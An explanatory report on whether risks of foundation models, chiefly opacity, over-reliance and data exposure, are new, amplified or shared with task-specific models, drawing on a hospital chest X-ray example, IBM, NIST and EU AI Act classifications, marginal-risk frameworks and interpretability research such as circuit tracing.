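# Unique risks of foundation models: inscrutability, automation complacency and data ownership

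## Foundation models and task-specific models

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on a broad body of data, which its developers or others can adapt to many jobs. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but others work on medical images, brain recordings or molecules. A task-specific model, the older kind, does one defined job, such as flagging a suspicious payment or finding a tumour on a scan. People worry in particular that nobody can see how foundation models work, that users stop checking what they produce, and that the companies behind them gain control of sensitive data. Whether any of these worries is unique to foundation models depends on how they differ from task-specific models, and the distinction is less clear than the names suggest.

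The term "foundation model" dates from 2021, when more than 100 people at Stanford University wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). The report defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". It also discusses emergence, meaning abilities nobody designed, and homogenisation, meaning that many applications rely on a few models. The group found "language model" too narrow, and thought "general-purpose model" failed to convey that a foundation model is unfinished and still has to be adapted. "General-purpose AI" has still become a near-synonym, and is the usual term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 independent experts.

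### Learning from labels

Modern models of both kinds are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses them to compute an output for each new input.

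Task-specific models usually learn from data that people have labelled. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects epileptic seizures in EEG recordings, which trace the brain's electrical activity. Experts mark each segment of the recordings "seizure" or "non-seizure", and training links patterns in the signal to those two labels. A neurologist may spend days going through recordings to extract seconds or minutes of relevant activity, and good practice often calls for several experts to review the same data. Very few labelled examples exist for some conditions, such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which affects about one person in a million each year. The finished model can detect only what its labels covered, so developers who also want to detect schizophrenia have to start again with a new set of labels.

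### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining avoids the labelling by taking the right answers from the data. Developers hide part of each example and train the model to predict the hidden part. Google trained BERT, an early language model, to fill in blanked-out words from the words on either side. Other language models predict the next word from the words before it. Because nobody has to label the data, the training set can contain billions or trillions of examples.

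The method does not require text. Hanley and colleagues describe models that learn by predicting a masked stretch of a brain recording from what comes before and after it. Chia, Antaki and colleagues (2024) describe their group's own model, RETFound, in *Foundation models in ophthalmology*. They trained it on 1.3 million ordinary images and then on 1.6 million retinal images. They masked 75% of each image, and the model had to reconstruct the missing patches.

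A model can fill gaps in pictures of eyes well only if its weights come to encode regularities in the data. Filling the gaps has no clinical use, but the same regularities help with other tasks, so adapting the model to them takes much less labelled data than training a new one.

One way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task. Chia and colleagues fine-tuned RETFound for 13 tasks, from diagnosing eye disease to predicting heart attacks and strokes. They also describe REMEDIS, a Google framework for medical images, which needed 93% fewer labels than ordinary supervised training to adapt a model to an outside dataset. Hanley and colleagues cite a brain model that needed only five examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. Those are research results, and Hanley and colleagues caution that real-world reliability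 "remain[s] to be seen". Chatbot developers also fine-tune their models, partly on human judgements of which answers are better.

The other way is prompting, in which a user writes an instruction in ordinary language, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model produces an output that fits it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate a sentence even though its developers had not trained it specifically for translation. It had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody had anticipated its ability to pick up a task from a prompt.

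Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a hospital that fine-tunes on its medical records leaves some trace of them in the model. Prompting does not change the weights, so a record in a prompt affects only the answer to that prompt, unless somebody keeps the prompt and later trains on it.

### Who holds the weights and who does what

Weights are files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Most of these open-weight models are not open source, because the developer does not release the training data or the training code. Other developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Customers send inputs to these hosted models over the internet and get outputs back through an app or an API, an interface that lets one company's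 software send requests to another's. Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them and has little means of seeing what people do with them. But an organisation that downloads the model can run it on its own machines and keep sensitive data in-house. With a hosted model, the organisation sends its data to the supplier, who can also change or withdraw the model.

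In this report, the developer trains the model, the deployer puts it to use in an organisation or product, and the user writes the prompt or reads the output. The EU's AI Act has similar terms for the first two. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" places a model or system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is a body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

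In *Foundation models in brief*, Schneider (2022) expected AI development to split between companies that provide foundation models and companies that adapt them. A small firm can, for example, fine-tune a large company's model and sell the result to a third party. This usually doesn't make the small firm a provider of the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidance on general-purpose AI, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Few fine-tuning jobs use nearly that much.

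### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants help with its chest X-rays and has two products to choose from.

A task-specific model might be a classifier for a single condition, such as a collapsed lung. Its developer trains it on chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled as showing a collapsed lung or not. It gives each new image a score, and images that score above a threshold move to the top of the radiologist's queue. It runs on the hospital's own computers.

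The other is a general model that a technology company hosts. The hospital sends the X-ray, the patient's record and a prompt asking for a radiology report. The model returns the report in full sentences, and the radiologist is supposed to check and sign it. The company is the developer, the hospital the deployer and the radiologist the user. The patient, whose data the system processes and whose treatment depends on the result, has none of these roles.

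The second product is hypothetical but plausible. Chia and colleagues describe Med-PaLM Multimodal, a proof-of-concept system from Google that handles text, medical images and genomic data with one set of weights. On a sample of chest X-rays, clinicians preferred its reports to radiologists' in 40% of cases. Preference is weaker evidence than a count of missed diagnoses, but it shows that the reports were good enough to compete with radiologists'.

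### Five differences that can come apart

The hospital's two products differ in at least five ways, and it is easy to argue as if one difference implied the others.

| | Chest X-ray classifier | Hosted general model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small enough for the hospital's own computers | Many billions of weights |
| Breadth of training data | Labelled chest X-rays | Text and images of many kinds |
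| Range of uses | One | Many, including some its developer never planned |
| Form of output | A score for one condition | Free-form text |
| Dependence on an outside supplier | Low once installed | Every request goes through the company |

Schneider's comparison of foundation models with earlier deep learning rightly lists size, adaptability, prompting and labelling separately. But it still compares two sets of properties, and it describes the models of 2022. Comparing whole sets does little to help trace a risk to its cause. If patient data leave the hospital because the model is hosted elsewhere, a hosted classifier has the same problem, while an open-weight general model running on the hospital's own computers does not. If size makes a model hard to understand, a very large model built for one narrow task should be just as hard to understand.

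The fifth difference is the least strict, and its cause is economic. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a hospital will not build its own. However, it can download one. The seller of a classifier can also host it and require the hospital to send every X-ray.

Size is a poor guide to whether a model is a foundation model. BERT has only a few hundred million weights, far fewer than GPT-3, yet Bommasani and colleagues count it as a foundation model and date the start of the era to its adoption. Developers could adapt it to a wide range of language tasks. They could also download it and use it without sending data to a supplier. After fine-tuning, it usually produced a label or a score rather than an essay. Google used it as one signal among others in its search engine, so a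 foundation model can be part of a product with a single purpose. BERT would look less like a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The European Commission quotes one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, under which at least a billion parameters (roughly, weights) and large-scale self-supervised training together indicate generality.

A task-specific model can be as large as many foundation models. For example, a large video platform might have a recommender system of that size, trained on the clicks of a billion viewers. Its training data would be vast, though all of one type. The system only ranks videos and can't generate text, and the platform that runs it probably built it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a system that ranks web search results as a standard example of narrow AI, and a recommender belongs in the same category.

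European regulators had to deal with this case because they wanted a rule based on computation. Their guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft had set the figure ten times lower. According to a summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the guidelines exclude models that exceed the threshold but only transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast the weather or play games. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that a model below the threshold may still count if it is general enough. Computation is therefore a first filter, and the range of things a model can do decides whether it counts.

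The *International AI Safety Report* lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, although most people would say it does a single job, predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The report's reason is that scientists can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing certain peptides. AlphaFold 3 has many uses within one science and none outside it. It would not meet the European indicative test, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text, though it could still qualify by the route that Freshfields describes. Both classifications are reasonable. They differ because the first is based on adaptability and the second on free-form output, and people who write rules have to choose which property to use.

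The hospital's classifier could also be a borderline case. The gains that Google's researchers found with REMEDIS extended to chest X-rays, so a developer today might well build a collapsed-lung detector by fine-tuning a pretrained image model. The product would still give one score for one condition on the hospital's own machine, and the radiologist could not tell from the screen that it was built on a foundation model. It would also inherit any flaws in that model. To keep the comparison simple, the classifier in the hospital pair is one whose developer trained it only on labelled chest X-rays.

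## What it means for a risk to be unique to foundation models

The hospital's classifier and general model share many faults. Both can miss a collapsed lung, and the radiologist may have no idea why. So a risk posed by a foundation model doesn't necessarily come from its being a foundation model.

A risk is new if only foundation models pose it, amplified if other models pose it too but foundation models increase it, and shared if both kinds of model pose it to the same degree. One can sort a risk by asking whether, and to what degree, a task-specific system doing the same job would pose it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, so a foundation model can amplify a risk by making the harm more frequent or more severe.

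The general model could also reduce a risk by missing fewer collapsed lungs than the classifier did. None of the three terms covers this case.

The comparison is fair only if the imagined system matches the foundation model in everything except the property suspected of causing the risk. For example, the hospital should compare a hosted general model with a hosted classifier. If only the general model were hosted, an effect of hosting would look like an effect of generality.

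Whether a risk is unique also depends on how it is worded. General models sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, which most people call hallucination and NIST calls confabulation. A classifier can't do this because it can't write, but it can flag a collapsed lung in a healthy patient. That patient may then get an unnecessary chest drain, just as they might if the false finding were written in a sentence. "Invented text" is therefore a new risk, while "a false finding that a doctor acts on" is an old one that foundation models may or may not amplify. The second wording is usually better because it names the harm, though the first would matter if doctors believed a well-written paragraph more readily than a score.

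### How IBM, NIST and the EU draw the line

IBM's *AI risk atlas* is a catalogue of risks that businesses can consult before they deploy AI. It gives each entry one of three tags. "Traditional" risks apply to older models as well as to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Generative AI makes "amplified" risks worse and introduces "specific" ones. The paper *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) defines and tags 67 entries, of which 32 are amplified, 24 specific and 11 traditional. The entries closest to the worries about opacity, unchecked output and sensitive data are as follows.

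| Entry | What it covers | IBM's tag |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplainable output | Explanations of an output are difficult, imprecise or impossible to get | Amplified |
| Lack of model transparency | Poor documentation of the model, and no insight into its inner workings | Traditional |
| Over- or under-reliance | A person trusts the output too much or too little | Amplified |
| Personal information in data | Personal details in the training or fine-tuning data | Traditional |
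| Confidential information in data | Business or other secrets in the same data | Amplified |
| Reidentification | Someone works out whom a record describes after the names are gone | Traditional |
| Data usage rights restrictions | Licences or terms of service limit the use of data for building models | Amplified |
| Data privacy rights alignment | A request to remove data could force an organisation to retrain the model | Amplified |
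| Membership inference attack | An attacker finds out whether a record was in the training data | Amplified |
| Personal or confidential information in a prompt | The supplier may store it or reuse it, or the model may disclose it | Specific |
| Exposing personal or confidential information | The model reveals such details in its output | Amplified |

IBM, then, doesn't regard opacity or over-reliance as new. Among the data entries in the table, only those about prompts have the "specific" tag.

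The tags are expert judgements, and some are hard to reconcile. "No insight into its inner workings" is close to "explanations are impossible to get", yet one is tagged traditional and the other amplified. Personal details in training data are tagged traditional and business secrets amplified, although Bagehorn and colleagues describe the same danger for both, that the model may disclose them. They attribute unexplainable output partly to "complex deep learning architectures" and inaccessible training data. But a modern X-ray classifier also has such an architecture, and its developer can also keep its training data secret. These reasons explain why foundation models are opaque, but don't show that these models are more opaque than other neural networks.

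IBM's "specific" tag on prompts looks too strong, because the supplier of a hosted classifier could also keep a patient's scan and train on it. But a classifier accepts only the input its designers planned for, whereas people can type anything into a prompt, including things nobody asked them for, which is a reason to call the risk amplified.

The tags also compare generative AI with older models, which is slightly different from comparing foundation models with task-specific ones. BERT, an early language model that usually gives a label or a score once fine-tuned, is a foundation model but not generative AI. IBM has since applied the idea of amplification so broadly that it no longer distinguishes some risks from others. In *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, IBM says that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, amplify "all the risks" of earlier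 AI.

NIST's guidance, AI 600-1, lists 12 risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI without separating the two. The Human-AI Configuration entry includes automation bias and over-reliance, and the Data Privacy entry covers the leakage and unauthorised use of sensitive data. Opacity has no entry of its own, and the closest one covers untraceable components from outside suppliers.

Merging the classes does little harm in a checklist for organisations, but anyone who cites AI 600-1 as evidence that over-reliance is unique to generative AI has misread it. In its draft of April 2024, NIST included a risk that also exists without generative AI. It noted that older, non-generative systems already make harmful guesses about people, and gave the example of online advertisers who inferred that a woman was pregnant before her family knew. Generative AI might make such guesses more accurate,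 according to the draft, which would amplify an existing risk.

The EU's category of "systemic risk" rests on a different comparison. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, 100 times the indicative threshold for counting as general-purpose. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps both conditions.

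The Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This compares a model with other foundation models, so the hospital can't use the category to judge whether a classifier would be safer.

Computation also only approximates capability. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the Act, includes a recital that describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations" and says the threshold is expected to change over time. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reports the criticism that developers can now get more capability from less computation through methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. A model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it, and either can leak a patient's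 record.

### Marginal risk

Tags don't measure how much a model adds to a risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this, in the context of the debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights. Some researchers pointed out that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both were right, and they disagreed because they had different baselines in mind.

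Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
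4. Look for evidence that the models add to the harm in spite of those defences. A filter that catches phishing emails may catch them whoever or whatever wrote them.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding weaknesses in software, because attackers had long used automated tools to do this and defenders could use the tools too. The second threat was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated over 100,000. But open models let people without skills produce such images of a specific person, some of the models could run on a phone, and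 nobody could recall them once they were released. The marginal risk was therefore considerable, which makes this an amplified risk in the terms used above.

The February 2024 verdict on software weaknesses rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far more capable at this work, so the verdict can't be applied to today's models. This shows why the sixth step is needed.

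Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't by itself show that open models increase the risk to society.

The framework covers deliberate misuse, while hospitals worry mostly about accidents, but its steps carry over fairly well. The threat becomes a radiologist signing a report that misses a collapsed lung. The existing risk is how often that happens now, with the classifier or with no software, and the existing defences include second readings and the doctor who examines the patient. The evidence would be a count of missed collapsed lungs under each arrangement. The hospital could respond to a worse result by requiring more second readings. It would also have to state its assumptions, such as that radiologists check the output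 of both products equally carefully.

The method works best for amplified risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tells analysts to first estimate the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimate what the models add. It makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no baseline. For a new risk, the marginal risk is the whole risk. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their framework misses dangers nobody has thought of yet and doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

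### The choice of comparator

This invented example shows why the baseline matters. A group of hospitals puts 10,000 chest X-rays a year through the classifier, which errs in 6% of them, or 600 cases. Staff check the output but miss 30% of the errors, so 180 go uncaught. The general model errs in 4%, or 400 cases, and if staff again miss 30%, 120 go uncaught.

On this one job, the general model has cut the number of uncaught errors by a third. But staff can also use it for other jobs, such as writing discharge letters and summarizing patients' records, and soon the group is using it for 20. If every job has 10,000 cases and the same error rates, 2,400 errors go uncaught across all 20. Whether that is better or worse than before depends on how those jobs were done previously.

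| What the general model replaces | Uncaught errors before | Uncaught errors now |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier, on one job | 180 | 120 |
| Twenty classifiers, one for each job | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| One classifier, and unaided staff on 19 jobs | 2,080 | 2,400 |
| One classifier, and 19 jobs that nobody did | 180 | 2,400 |

The row with unaided staff is based on another invented figure, 100 errors let through in every 10,000 cases by people working alone. If they let through about 117, the totals before and after would be equal. So the hospitals can't know whether the general model has made things worse until they measure how well people did those jobs without it.

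If nobody did the 19 jobs before, uncaught errors rise more than thirteenfold. That may be terrible, but leaving a job undone can also hurt people. If nobody used to search old scans for missed tumours, a model that overlooks some but finds most of them still helps patients. The table also counts a misspelt name in a letter the same as a missed tumour.

Everything above assumes that staff check the two products equally well. A better model may be no safer in use if people check it less. If staff missed 45% of the general model's errors instead of 30%, 180 errors would get through on the X-ray job, and the model would lose its advantage over the classifier.

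On these figures, the general model does not amplify the risk of uncaught errors per case, but it may amplify the total risk because of its range of uses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* makes a similar point about accidents such as bad health advice, which are likely to increase with the number of users. The paper is about companies' safety policies, but the same arithmetic applies to a hospital. Anyone who claims that foundation models amplify a risk should therefore specify whether they mean the risk in each use or the total over all uses. The total also doesn't show whether the errors are independent, which they may not be when all 20 jobs rely on one model.

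AI companies face a similar problem when they report marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The choice matters more as more models are released. If each new model let through 5% more errors than the one before, no single comparison would cause alarm, but after ten releases errors would be up by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against this kind of gradual increase, particularly for open-weight models, where a developer could justify each release by comparing it with the last.

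*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which use criteria fixed in advance to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. A hospital could do the same by setting a limit on uncaught errors that doesn't depend on the previous system's record.

### Whether uniqueness matters for policy

One could object that policymakers shouldn't care whether a risk is new or unique to foundation models, since an old risk can be far graver than a new one and a shared risk harms a patient just as much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example that supports this objection: a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. Similarly, if an old hazard kills 10,000 people a year and AI raises the toll by 5%, 500 more people die each year. Preventing those deaths deserves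 more money than a wholly new hazard that kills 20 people, even though the new hazard may get more attention.

This seems right as an argument about priorities, but it also exposes a weakness in how the industry decides which risks to cover. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, published the *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which describes safety frameworks as most useful where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" and is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". That focus is sensible for a document about the most advanced models, but it would exclude a grave risk that they merely share with older tools, and someone else would have to address that risk.

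The remedy for a risk depends on its cause. If patient data reach a supplier because the model is hosted, the hospital can run a model on its own machines, but replacing a hosted general model with a hosted classifier would still send the data to a supplier. If uncaught errors rise because staff use one model for 20 jobs, the hospital can restrict the jobs, but a small improvement in the model's accuracy won't help much. If they rise because staff have stopped checking, the hospital has to change how staff work. NIST says more generally that risks within a model may need different remedies from risks in its use, or from those that arise when many organisations depend on the same model.

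Existing rules may also be poorly suited to foundation models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate the most advanced general-purpose systems and were written for narrow ones. For example, a requirement to test a model for its intended purpose is straightforward to apply to a collapsed-lung detector, but much harder to apply to a model that will do jobs its developer never thought of.

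The objection and the reply are compatible, because how much to spend on a risk and what to spend it on are separate decisions. Still, knowing that a risk is "amplified" helps a policymaker very little without knowing which property amplifies it, and IBM's tags and NIST's list mostly omit that information.

Whether a risk is unique or shared matters when a government is deciding whether foundation models need their own rules. If other software shares the risk, a rule that covers only foundation models leaves the same harm unaddressed elsewhere, and a hospital could avoid the rule by buying a task-specific product with the same fault. If the risk comes from foundation models' adaptability, a rule for all medical software would burden the makers of simple classifiers without benefiting the patients those classifiers are used on.

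## Opacity, and whether size makes it worse

The hospital's radiologist can't tell why the classifier flagged one chest X-ray but not the next, or why the general model described a shadow as a collapsed lung. IBM's tags don't establish whether foundation models are harder to understand than other neural networks. The answer depends on what counts as understanding a model, and on what researchers find when they study the internals of large and small models.

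### What opacity means

A system is opaque when people don't know how it reaches its outputs. Much of the philosophical discussion starts from Paul Humphreys's paper on scientific simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether to accept the result. The process is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible to know them all.

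Under this definition, opacity depends on the person, because an engineer may know things about a system that a doctor doesn't. The definition also makes it very hard for a system to count as transparent. Even a small image classifier can need over a billion multiplications for one image, which would take a person more than 30 years at one per second. If opacity only means that no human can follow the whole process, both of the hospital's products are opaque, and making a model a thousand times larger doesn't make it more opaque.

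To compare how opaque systems are, we need to know why people don't understand them. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) gives three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret. The people who deal with the system may lack the expertise to read it. Or the system may be so large and complex, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert who has the code can't follow it. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching people addresses a lack of expertise, but neither does much about complexity. Stahl's *Ethical Issues of AI* (2021) likewise treats opacity as a feature of machine learning in general, one that commercial confidentiality can make worse.

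It also matters what people don't know. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) separates knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of the code that carries it out, and knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and data involved. Engineers understand the short code that runs a neural network, but nobody wrote down the procedure that training built into the weights. As for particular runs, a hospital that holds a model's weights can record every number the model computes for a patient. If an outside provider hosts the model, the hospital can't record these numbers and may not know whether the same version handled two patients on the same day.

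Inscrutability is the opacity that would remain even if a competent person had the weights, code and training data. Other opacity comes from a lack of access or skill, neither of which depends on the model's size. So if size makes models harder to understand, it must do so by making them more inscrutable.

### Two small models that nobody could see into

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a statistician with the formula could have followed it. But Epic kept the details proprietary, so the doctors who received the alerts couldn't see how the model produced them.

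*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model was small and simple, and it was opaque only because its workings were kept secret.

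In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The group had the weights, the code and the data, and looked for the cause, but body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases with an AUC of 0.61. The classifiers still worked on images from different parts of the body, and on images filtered until a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

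This is inscrutability in a task-specific model. A collapsed-lung classifier could pick up race in the same way and perform worse for some patients as a result, and the radiologist would have no way to notice. The inscrutability may not be permanent, however. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) later traced part of the effect to differences in how hospitals take and process the images.

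Opacity, then, isn't a new risk, but foundation models could still amplify it.

### The argument from size

The argument that they do usually runs as follows.

1. Larger models are harder to understand.
2. People can't check a model they don't understand.
3. Foundation models are larger than task-specific models.
4. So people can check foundation models less well, which makes them less safe.

The claim that foundation models are larger is true only as a generalisation, since BERT is small and some recommender systems are huge. The conclusion also goes a bit too far, because a model that nobody has checked may work well, even though its users have no good reason to believe that it does. But that is a serious enough problem in a hospital that the argument is worth considering if its other two claims are true.

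A large model might be harder to understand than a small one because each of its parts is harder to make sense of, or only because it has far more parts.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could understand individual units inside nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. A unit is a small detector that responds to some feature of an image, such as a texture or a curve. For each randomly chosen unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who understood the unit would be right nearly every time, compared with half the time for someone guessing. The experiment covered 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses.

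People scored about 80% when the examples were real photographs, whatever the model. Neither model size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, though most of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

Two of the nine models offer a nearly ideal comparison between a foundation model and a task-specific one, because they have the same size and architecture (ResNet-50). The task-specific model was trained on about a million labelled images. The other, a small foundation model, was a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, and it was trained on 400 million captioned images. Its units were about as easy to interpret as those of the task-specific model.

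The 80% score also makes all nine models look more interpretable than they are. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, scores fell sharply. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is only part of what the unit does.

Examining a model unit by unit costs more as the number of units grows. The researchers estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, covering a language model with five million neurons would cost about $18 million. This would give only a rough idea of each neuron and would not show how the neurons work together.

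OpenAI tried to automate this work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 some text along with the activity of one neuron in a smaller model, and had it write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the group scored the explanation by how well the prediction matched the actual activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

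This is weak evidence that larger language models are harder to interpret. A low score might mean that the neuron is hard to explain, or only that GPT-4 explained it badly. It might also mean that single neurons are the wrong thing to study, as most researchers in the field now think.

### Tracing circuits in large models

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger models were no easier to read in their experiment. They mention superposition as one reason scale might have helped, since larger models have more room to keep concepts apart.

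Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with superposition by building a more readable stand-in for part of the model. The method, which they developed at the AI company Anthropic, has four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons out of "features". Only a small share of features are active at once, and many of them match a concept that a person can name.
2. Run the model on a prompt, and draw a graph of which features influenced which others and, through them, the output.
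3. Prune the graph to the parts that matter most. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and costs about a fifth of the explanation.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap a feature, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

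In one of their cases, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't use the word. The strongest inputs to those features were the pregnancy and the blood pressure, and a doctor would recognise this reasoning as sensible. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

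In another case, the model recommended asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. This was a good question, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed heart failure against a blocked artery or had reached the question by some cruder association. They warn against taking the work as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

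The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model can also go wrong without anyone noticing, since it may reach the same output as the original by a different route. The method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another without showing why.

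Ameisen and colleagues also report figures for a small 18-layer model, which allow a rough comparison by size. The best replacement for the small model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the best one for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. An average of 235 features were active for each word or word fragment in Haiku, against 88 in the small model. So Haiku's replacement was less accurate despite having three times as many features, and it had more active features to interpret. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a still larger replacement would presumably have fitted Haiku better, but this is the most direct sign that inscrutability grows with size.

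In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracing software that works on popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A university could use it to study a general model that a hospital has downloaded. Only the supplier can study a hosted model this way, so secrecy prevents outsiders from making the model less inscrutable even where current tools could help.

### Training a model to be readable

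In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the model itself simpler. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they then deleted everything the model didn't need. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

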